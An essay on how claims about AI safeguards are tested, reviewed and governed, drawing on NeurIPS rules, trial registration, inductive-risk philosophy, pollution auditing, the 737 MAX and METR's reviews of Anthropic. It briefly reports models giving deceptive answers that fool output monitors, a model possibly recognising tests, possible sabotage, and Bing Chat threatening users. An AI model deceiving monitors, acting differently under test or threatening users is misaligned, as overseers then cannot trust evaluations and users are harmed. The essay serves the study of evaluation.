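NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to attach a checklist that covers their claims, the work's limitations, reproducibility, and access to data and code. It rejects papers without the checklist before review, and may also reject papers that break its formatting rules or exceed its nine-page limit.

It is much more lenient about the answers. Authors may withhold their code if they explain why, and reviewers should not reject a paper for that alone unless the code is central to the contribution. A paper with no checklist is rejected, but reviewers weigh an unfavourable answer as one factor among others.

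Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) report in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the other main conferences, ICML, ICLR and the language-technology conference ACL, adopted the reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. ICML and ICLR encourage authors to share code but do not require it for acceptance.

Peer review recognises refutations as contributions. The 2026 NeurIPS reviewer instructions list "Negative Results" as a type of contribution with its own guidelines, and the conference also invites reproducibility studies accepted by the journal TMLR. A student who shows that a well-known filter fails can therefore hope for some credit, even without inventing a better one.

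But none of these rules requires an adaptive attack. If the company submitted a paper reporting that its filter blocked 300 fixed requests, and included the requests, the code and the error bars, the paper would meet every formal requirement. A reviewer who knew the 2019 guidance might recommend rejection, but another might be impressed. In 2021, NeurIPS measured how much decisions depend on who reviews a paper by sending 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about 23% of them, and one committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

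### The NeurIPS proposal and secret models

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed stricter rules for claims about the safety of the most advanced models. The rules would apply to any paper that argues a model is safe enough to release, is below a danger threshold, or has adequate mitigations. Reporting that a filter blocks 94% of harmful requests would not trigger the rules by itself, but claiming that the filter makes the model safe to release would.

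They complain that the most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce. They cite a 2025 index in which AI developers averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency and no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. They also cite two studies. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that comparisons of attack success rates often use measurements that aren't comparable. Panfilov and colleagues found that some models answer dangerous requests with deceptive responses that fooled every output-based monitor in the study, which makes benchmark scores based on such monitors unreliable.

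Vishwarupe and colleagues chose Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as their example because disclosure about it was unusually good. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published evaluations. Even so, Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not reproduce the results that mattered for safety.

Under the proposal, authors would list every safety claim in the paper and, for each one, state which version of the model they tested, in what setting and with which safeguards running. These details would have distinguished the two refusal rates SecureBio found for GPT-6.2 Astra, with and without its classifiers. Authors would also report the uncertainty in every number and choose one of three levels of disclosure, which reviewers could challenge.

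| Disclosure | Who could examine the evidence on a filter | What the paper could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | That the filter is adequate, if the results support it |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | The same, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the company | Nothing about adequacy, since the results count only as context |

In the first year, NeurIPS would add five questions to its checklist. In the second, it would try out a confidential panel of five to seven people, none of them from AI companies, on at most five papers. From the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing how open their evidence was. Sanctions would range from a request for revision to desk rejection for authors who claimed secrecy in bad faith.

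The main difficulty is that the models are secret and some of the evidence should be too, such as requests that succeed in getting a model to help with a biological weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified science already examine sensitive material in private. Authors currently face few consequences for keeping their evidence secret. The best part of the proposal is therefore the restricted level, because a company that showed its evidence to nobody could no longer use the paper to argue that its filter was adequate.

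Confidential review would still be weaker than ordinary reproduction, because the panel could check the requests and the scoring but could not rerun the test unless the company also gave it the model. The new rules also would not require an adaptive attack, so incorporating the 2019 guidance would make them much more useful.

### How medical journals got trials registered

Medical journal editors have already used their control over publication to change how researchers run experiments. A trial of a heart drug can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure. If the drug does nothing and the researchers test ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. They can then write the paper as though that outcome had been the trial's main target from the start.

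The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced in 2004 that its members would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it publicly before enrolling patients. The rule took effect in July 2005, and trials already under way had until September to register. Zarin, Tse and Ide found that the number of trials in the main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005. The editors could not fine or license anyone, but researchers and drug companies needed their journals.

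Registration may also have changed what trials found. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

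Registration is a plausible cause because 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of these trials might have reported success.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study cannot show that registration caused the change. No early trial registered in advance and every late one did, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin found some rival explanations unlikely. For example, about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. But with only 55 trials, the study is too small to establish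 what caused the change.

The study also doesn't test the editors' 2005 rule. By its dates, 13 of the 25 later trials were published before 2005, and only one of those showed a benefit, so the decline had already happened. Eighteen of the 25 were first funded before 2000, so many of them probably registered partway through.

AI companies could register tests of their safeguards in the same way. Before a red team started, the company would record who would attack, for how long, and what result would count as failure. If the company ran the test five times and reported only the one clean run, it would then have to explain the four failures. The NeurIPS proposal has no such step, because authors would list their claims when they submit the paper, after they know the results.

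### One significance threshold or a reason for each

Scientists have also argued about whether a field should share one threshold. In many sciences a result counts as "significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that data at least this extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. *Redefine Statistical Significance*, published online in 2017 by Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors, proposed lowering the threshold for new discoveries to 0.005.

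A numerical example illustrates their argument. Suppose researchers test 1,100 ideas, of which 100 are true, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting a true one. They will find 80 real effects. At the 0.05 threshold they will also get 50 false alarms from the 1,000 wrong ideas, so 38% of their discoveries will be false. At 0.005 they will get only five false alarms, or 6% of their discoveries, but each study will need about 70% more participants to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. Benjamin and colleagues would call results between the two thresholds "suggestive" and did not want journals to reject them.

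Daniël Lakens and 87 co-authors replied in *Justify Your Alpha* (2018) that no single threshold, which statisticians call alpha, suits every study. A false positive does far more damage when it sends a whole field in the wrong direction than when it concerns a cheap, harmless treatment. Larger studies also use money that could have paid for replications. Lakens and his colleagues wanted researchers to choose a threshold for each study before seeing the data, and to explain the choice.

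The reply fits the L/(L + B) rule, which requires less certainty for a spam filter than for a filter against biological weapons. But letting each author pick a threshold looks much like letting each developer write its own acceptance criteria. A shared threshold is crude, but an author cannot change it to fit a disappointing result. Justifying a threshold works best when the author commits to the reasons in advance and someone with no stake in the result judges them.

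Using the stricter significance threshold in AI safety would also make safeguards look better. Benjamin and colleagues were worried about people who want to find an effect, whereas a developer usually hopes to find none. Suppose a trial compares novices who use the protected model with novices who use only a search engine, and the first group does better with a p-value of 0.02. At a threshold of 0.05, the developer has to report that the model helps. At 0.005, it could report "no significant uplift", and it could make that result more likely by running a small study.

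Putting the burden of proof on the developer would avoid this problem. The developer would have to show that even the upper confidence limit on how much the model helps falls below an agreed margin.

### Too many papers, and claims that avoid review

All of this depends on people having time to check claims. Most AI research appears first on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Boboris attributes the growth in submissions partly to AI tools that make research faster. From October 1, arXiv limits each person to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time.

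arXiv's volunteer moderators were spending much of their time on a small group of authors who submitted many poor papers, so good papers could wait days or weeks (Gault, 2026). arXiv's cap on submissions per author, which it calls a stopgap, did not reduce total submissions at first. The server received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

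Avasthi (2026) objects that how much science enters the record now depends on volunteers' time, when it should depend on how much science is being done. The cap could be particularly awkward for critics. It applies to the person who submits a paper and not to the co-authors, so large groups can take turns submitting, as telescoper (2026) points out. A researcher working alone who broke three companies' filters in October could post only two of the results there that month, unless they combined results in one paper.

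Moderators do not check whether a defence works, either. According to CERN Courier (2026), they can suspend an author for a year over unchecked AI output, but only on "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to papers that do not exist. A well-presented paper with a worthless test of a filter would pass moderation. Peer reviewers are supposed to catch that, but they are also overloaded. NeurIPS alone received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, while the confidential panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues want would handle five.

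The most important claims about mitigations may never reach a reviewer. Developers usually make them in system cards, the safety documents they publish when they release a model, which need no editor's approval. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies still submit their best technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks. That is probably true of a new training method, but it is less convincing for a claim that a particular filter is good enough, because the company needs that claim on launch day and a conference takes months to decide. If NeurIPS made such claims harder to publish, a company could leave them out of the paper and keep them in the system card.

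Critics can challenge a claim in a system card without waiting for a conference, but developers can close the accounts of people who try to break their safeguards. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for a legal and technical "safe harbour" to protect researchers who do so in good faith. Researchers also face limits on what they can publish. The most persuasive proof that a filter for dangerous biological information has failed is the answer it let through, which a responsible researcher will not publish. Other researchers then cannot confirm the failure, and the company can reply that the answer was wrong or harmless.

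A refutation also does not force a developer to withdraw or repair a defence. After Nasr and colleagues published, the makers of the 12 defences had no obligation to do either. Medical editors had more influence because drug companies need published trials to persuade doctors, and because a regulator separately decides whether they may sell a drug. An AI developer can sell a model without any published paper about its filter. Researchers have more influence over developers that signed the EU Code, because its "state of the art" duty could make testing only on fixed requests inadequate.

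## Is the threshold a scientific or a political decision?

Many proposals would have scientists determine what the evidence shows and governments decide how much risk is acceptable. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether these two jobs can be separated. Their dispute concerns inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Suppose testers send 1,000 dangerous requests to the biological-weapons filter and it blocks 970. Of the 30 answers that get through, four are complete and correct, eight are useless, and 18 are partly useful, perhaps because they name the right technique but leave out a step. The rules allow a failure rate of at most 1%, so someone has to decide whether a partly useful answer counts as a failure.

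| How a partly useful answer counts | Failures | Failure rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a failure | 4 | 0.4% | Pass |
| Half a failure | 13 | 1.3% | Fail |
| A full failure | 22 | 2.2% | Fail |

A larger test would not settle this. With four failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.9%, so the pass is statistically sound. With 22 failures, the 95% lower limit is about 1.5%, so the fail is also statistically sound.

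### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) concluded that a scientist who accepts one must therefore have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The L/(L + B) rule expresses a similar idea, but Rudner applied the idea to science itself, arguing that if accepting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, then so is judging how bad the errors would be.

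Deciding that the evidence is sufficient is part of scientific work, which distinguishes Rudner's argument from the familiar complaint that scientists have biases or choose topics they care about. Rudner thought those arguments weak, because a critic can reply that topic choice comes before the scientific work and that bias spoils it. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves the question in that form.

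A tester who marks a partly useful answer as harmless accepts the hypothesis that the answer would not help an attacker much. The tester could reasonably accept this after a quick reading if the answer were about making a stink bomb, but doing so would be reckless if it were about a pathogen.

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) rejects Rudner's premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. It argues that they should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to act on it. For example, a test showing that a batch of polio vaccine is fairly likely to be free of active virus might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children. A scientist who simply "accepts" or "rejects" the batch will therefore give bad advice to either the doctor or the vet. Always using the stricter standard does not solve the problem, because it would reject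 batches that are good enough for monkeys.

The same problem arises if a company uses the filter in both a public chat product and a version for vetted vaccine researchers. A partly useful answer is worrying in the public product, but it may be what the customer is paying for in the research version. On Jeffrey's view, the testers should report the 4, the 18 and the 8, which are much more informative than a single pass or fail, and let whoever is responsible for each product decide.

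Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report that a probability is p, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that it is p, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that the view needed a satisfactory theory of probability and did not resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities. The reply still has defenders, including Hatchwell, who draws on theories of rational belief in *Individual values and inductive risk*.

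Rudner's objection is a practical one for the filter. Someone has to read the 30 answers and sort them into three groups before the testers can report any numbers.

### Douglas and the rat livers

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, examined how scientists do this sort of sorting. Her main example is a study of rats given dioxin, an industrial pollutant, which Dow Chemical toxicologists published in 1978 and regulators relied on heavily. Pathologists examined slides of the same female rats' livers three times and got very different results. At the middle dose, pathologists found tumours in 20 of 50 rats in the original reading, 27 in a 1980 reading for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and nine in a 1990 reading requested by the paper industry.

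The seven pathologists who made the third reading used a newer classification system meant to make things clearer. They still disagreed, so they classified the slides by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules because of that reading.

A pathologist who calls every borderline slide non-cancerous will probably understate the danger, which harms the public, while one who calls them all cancerous will probably overstate it, which makes industry pay for unnecessary regulation. Douglas argues that pathologists who can foresee these consequences have to weigh them. Officials cannot do it later because they see only the totals.

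She finds similar choices before and after the sorting. Setting the level of statistical significance trades false alarms against missed dangers. When scientists interpret the results, they must assume either that dioxin has a safe dose or that it does not, and the data fit both assumptions. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

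Suppose a second grader, who worries more about missing a dangerous answer, reads the same 30 answers from the filter test and classes as complete seven of the 18 that the first grader called partly useful. That raises the number of complete answers to 11, a rate of 1.1%, and the filter fails even if partly useful answers are not counted. An official who receives only the first grader's totals would not know that the result depended on who graded the answers.

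Hiding the source of each item from the grader helps, but is not always enough. In the dioxin study, the pathologists could recognise the higher doses from other damage to the liver. Graders of AI answers could work without knowing whose filter they were testing, though a model's style might reveal it. Blinding also does not correct for a grader who is equally lenient with everyone, which matters when the rules set a fixed limit of 1%.

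Douglas does not think values can replace evidence. Wanting a filter to work is no reason to believe it does, and where an error is very unlikely, its consequences hardly matter. Classifying the 970 blocked requests requires no value judgments. The borderline cases do require them, and here there are enough of those cases to decide the result.

### Betz's hedged findings

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that moral and political values should be kept out of scientific conclusions, because if experts' moral views shape their findings, a handful of experts end up choosing goals that democratic institutions should choose. Betz considers the argument from inductive risk very strong if scientists have to give plain answers such as "the filter works". But he argues that they can instead report ranges, repeat the analysis with different models or confidence levels, and say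 what follows from each assumption.

Let w be the harm of a partly useful answer as a fraction of the harm of a complete one. By the first grader's count, the filter meets the 1% limit if

4 + 18w ≤ 10

which means that w is at most one-third. The testers can report exactly that: the filter passes if a partly useful answer does no more than a third of the harm of a complete one. They can add that by the second grader's count it fails whatever w is. Neither statement requires the testers to say how much harm is acceptable.

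Some of the disagreement about w is factual. A trial could measure how much faster novices progress with partly useful answers than without them. Until someone runs that trial, whoever writes the rules has to assume a value for w, and choosing it means deciding whether to risk helping an attacker or blocking legitimate biologists.

Douglas also has an answer to Betz, which he quotes from her later work. A statement of uncertainty may itself be wrong, and deciding that this further uncertainty doesn't matter is a moral judgement. Betz responds that scientists can weaken a claim until nobody can reasonably doubt it. In the filter test, they could say with great confidence that at most 3% of the requests produced a harmful answer, since only 30 answers got through. But this weaker claim is of little use here, because the limit is 1% and the official still would not know whether the filter had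 passed, which is what people disagree about.

Betz's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research and gives its authors guidance on how to express uncertainty. A reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that the panel still has to "translate" its claims. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise concludes that science advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons. The filter could require such a judgement too, because three ways of counting, two graders and two confidence levels give 12 results, and whoever writes the one-page summary for a minister has to choose which to put first.

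Hedging leaves fewer value judgements to the testers and makes the important ones easier to find, though it does not remove them all. Rudner and Betz disagree about whether science can be free of values, but Rudner also wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they were making. Both views support publishing the grading guide and the totals for borderline answers along with the failure rate.

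### Evidence for regulating and evidence for a filter

A related dispute is how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI at all. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that policymakers should pursue "highly committal" policy only for risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. It proposes first mapping the risks, studying how much AI adds to each, listing possible policies, and planning which would suit which conditions. This caution is reasonable, because a strict law based on a mistaken theory of harm could be expensive, hard to repeal and useless against the real danger.

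Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting the threshold too high can prevent governments from getting the evidence they are waiting for. Companies hold much of that evidence and have reasons not to share it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and there is no data on a disaster that has not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

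Casper and colleagues also point to industries that used demands for more proof to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called such a demand "always a formula for inaction and delay". They complain too that the article they criticize did not disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to companies. Those ties are a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

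The two sides partly agree. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about the process they follow, such as registering models, commissioning outside assessments and reporting incidents. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone the first kind. They argue that it is a reason to adopt the second kind, because those rules produce information and cost relatively little. If a reporting rule costs a hundredth of the harm it would prevent, it is worth having whenever the chance that the harm is real exceeds 1%. California's SB 53 has since made several measures of the second kind compulsory.

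Under this distinction, a government could already require developers to publish how they grade partly useful answers, even though the science is immature. A law that fixed the weight of those answers, w, at one-half and banned any model whose filter failed more than 1% of the time would need a better justification.

Both sides talk about "strong evidence", but it matters who has to provide it, as with the burden of proof in the American bills. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to have strong evidence of danger before they pass strict laws. That does not excuse developers for offering weak evidence that a filter works. Someone could consistently think that nobody knows enough either to write a good numerical limit into law or to call the filter effective. It would be much harder to defend a company that called the science too uncertain for regulation and then used the same science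 to claim that its filter works.

### What experts say about who should decide

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from researchers at Oxford, the OECD and GovAI, provides the most direct evidence of what specialists think. The team invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 researchers from outside it, and 166 of these 379 people took part in September and October 2024. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and about 127 of them answered the question of who should set thresholds.

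| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A panel including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement that companies alone should set thresholds was the least popular of all 98. Respondents objected much more mildly to governments setting thresholds alone, rating that statement closer to neutral than to "somewhat disagree". They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). For checking whether a system had exceeded a threshold, they preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

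The survey is weaker evidence about evidentiary thresholds because it defined a threshold as a point above which a developer needs additional mitigations, which is a capability or risk threshold. Someone could want a broad panel to decide how much risk is acceptable and still want a few statisticians to decide how many trials a filter test needs. Respondents agreed that it is still unclear which mitigations would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13), but the survey had no question about how much proof of adequacy they would want.

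The survey also did not test whether panels work. The panel option included nearly every group the respondents might belong to, whereas three of the other options each gave the decision to a single party, so its popularity is not surprising. It did not say who would choose the panel's members, how they would vote or what would happen if they could not agree. The seven pathologists who voted on the rat livers were also a panel, and a much more uniform one. Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative, noting that the sample was small, that respondents may have understood key terms differently, and that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The answers also date from 2024, before the EU or California had begun to enforce its rules.

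### Dividing the four decisions

A body that the public can hold to account should decide how much risk to tolerate, as the Commons committee concluded. The argument about inductive risk is compatible with this. Jeffrey and Betz wanted to keep scientists from making such choices for everyone else, and Rudner and Douglas never claimed that scientific training makes anyone better at making them.

Experts and an accountable body have to split the decision about what evidence counts. Experts should choose the attacks, calculate how many trials a given confidence level requires, and write the grading guide. The accountable body should choose the confidence level, the value of w and what happens when graders disagree, because each of these choices trades one group's losses against another's. Ministers or regulators can make these choices without grading biology answers themselves. For instance,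 testers could tell them that counting partly useful answers as full failures would force the company to tighten its filter until it refused another 3% of legitimate biology questions. Officials could then weigh those refusals against the extra protection.

Officials should make these choices before the test. Once they know that the filter passes for any w up to one-third, choosing w means deciding whether the company may release the model. Betz's conditional findings are therefore most useful for revising the rules before the next test, or for showing how narrowly a filter passed.

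Experts should run the tests, whoever employs them. They can also make the final ruling if the rules specify the limit, the confidence level, w and a procedure for disputed answers. If the rules require only that a filter be "sufficiently robust", whoever makes the ruling also sets the threshold, so an accountable body should make it.

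## Does independence make thresholds more credible?

An accountable body that rules on a filter still gets most of its facts from someone else. The main argument for independent assessment is that the developer has the most to gain from a favourable answer. But the developer also knows the filter best, and the main objection is that outsiders, though they have less to gain, usually know less about it.

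Both worries can be justified, as an invented example shows. Suppose the biological-weapons filter has a 50% chance of working, and every reviewer passes a filter that works. The company's own team would find the fault in 90% of broken filters but report only a third of the faults it found, so it would pass 70% of broken filters. An outsider who sees only the finished product would report every fault they found but find only 40%, so they would pass 60%. A pass from the company's team raises the probability that the filter works to 59%, and a pass from the outsider raises it to about 63%. If the outsider had the same access as the company's team, a pass would raise it to 91%.

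Nobody has measured these rates for AI reviewers, but economists have measured something similar for pollution auditors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire and pay a certified firm to audit them every year. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to practise. Even so, plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost to take, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

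The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system, in which each plant had a randomly assigned auditor who was paid from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees, while the other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

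Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from using better firms. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, polluted less.

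This is strong evidence that the way assessors are hired and paid affects what they report. It is also a reason for caution about proposals that rely mainly on licensing, because Gujarat's auditors already had licences to lose. But the experiment cannot show how much independence contributed on its own, because the plants got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforced one another. Without re-checks, a plant could still have bribed its assigned auditor, and auditors known to be lenient would still have attracted clients if they had not been assigned at random.

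### What AI regulators could copy

A government could copy the Gujarat experiment's assignment and payment rules almost unchanged. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose their own assessors, but an official could instead draw one at random from the licensed firms and pay it from a levy on developers. The difficulty is finding enough firms. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a few AI evaluators have had more access than ordinary users.

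Re-checks would have to be more frequent for AI assessments than they were in Gujarat. An auditor there who falsified ten readings had about an 89% chance that the colleges would re-measure at least one of them. At the same re-check rate, an assessor of AI mitigations who wrote one lenient report a year would have only a 20% chance of a re-check.

A re-check of an AI mitigation would also be harder to interpret. Two technicians who measure the same waste water with the same equipment should get similar numbers, and the law sets the limit. If a second red team breaks a filter that the first one passed, the second team may have been more skilled or luckier, or the company may have changed the filter in between. Without a standard for how long a filter must last, the first team's report may not even have been wrong. Paying assessors for accuracy would then reward them for guessing the second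 team's result.

Planting faults could solve part of this problem. An official could have a few engineers secretly weaken some copies of the filter, for example by removing its protection against one family of toxins, and see which assessors noticed. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. The method works only for faults that someone thinks of planting, and it would be much harder to apply to a broad judgement, such as whether a model is likely to sabotage its developer's work.

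### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot check every part of an airliner itself, so it relies heavily on the people with the most access, letting some of the manufacturer's employees make certification findings on its behalf. Boeing selected, paid and supervised the employees who did this for the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017.

Two of the planes crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times a flight-control system called MCAS pushed the nose down after a sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but Boeing designed MCAS to rely on one, contrary to an FAA requirement, according to a fact sheet from the House Transportation Committee (2020).

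Boeing's safety argument for MCAS also depended on how quickly pilots would react to a malfunction. FAA guidance assumed about four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

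The FAA's formal independence from Boeing did not make up for its lack of knowledge. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the agency had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved, to assess it independently. The House committee's majority staff accused Boeing of a lack of transparency and the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight", a phrase the committee highlighted in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The trade magazine Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that the investigators found Boeing had undue influence over the agency's decisions.

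In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which still lets the FAA delegate work to manufacturers' employees but requires the agency to approve those employees and assign them FAA advisers they can contact directly. Supervisors who interfere with their work can face fines. Before the FAA delegates findings about a critical design feature, it must review the assumptions about how people will behave. Manufacturers must also disclose more about safety-critical systems. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

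The rule about human behaviour would also be useful for AI safeguards. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the estimate of how long novices will keep trying can decide whether a filter passes, much as the four-second assumption supported the argument for MCAS. A regulator could leave most of the testing to the developer and still make its own check of that estimate.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

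The most direct evidence about AI comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments, in which an outsider judges whether a developer's evidence is good enough. These reviews mostly concern what models can and might do, not whether a particular filter works.

METR usually agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but disputed some of the reasoning. In October 2025, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, but thought the model could in theory be doing some "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. In March 2026, after reading the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) called several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. METR knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and worried that the model might have recognised when it was being tested.

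The sharpest disagreement came that May. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research in a way that led to catastrophe. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

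METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey mainly because its lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic would have got a unanimous result in its favour. METR also pointed out that the survey's title and wording hinted at the answer the company expected.

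Anthropic contacted five employees who had at first chosen a higher answer, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

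METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. METR relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated research in a dangerous field. A pre-release threshold would be hard to base on the record of use, because that record existed only after Anthropic had released the model.

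METR had the survey questions, some internal monitoring results and other unpublished material. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it allowed publication and redacted nothing. The review had little visible effect. METR dropped that objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer. METR could not require a better survey or suspend the model, and its review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

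### A threshold within the margin of error

Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated AI research by August 2026 (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026). It would cross the new threshold if its models were improving twice as fast as they had before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI was plausibly the reason (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated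 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR then made its own estimate of the pace in October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts progress on the main benchmark index at 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Nobody could use these figures to prove that the factor was below or above two. "Not yet" and "plausibly already" are both defensible readings, and the choice between them depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's public wording gave the company the benefit of the doubt. METR could tell readers how close the call was only because it had seen the private estimate.

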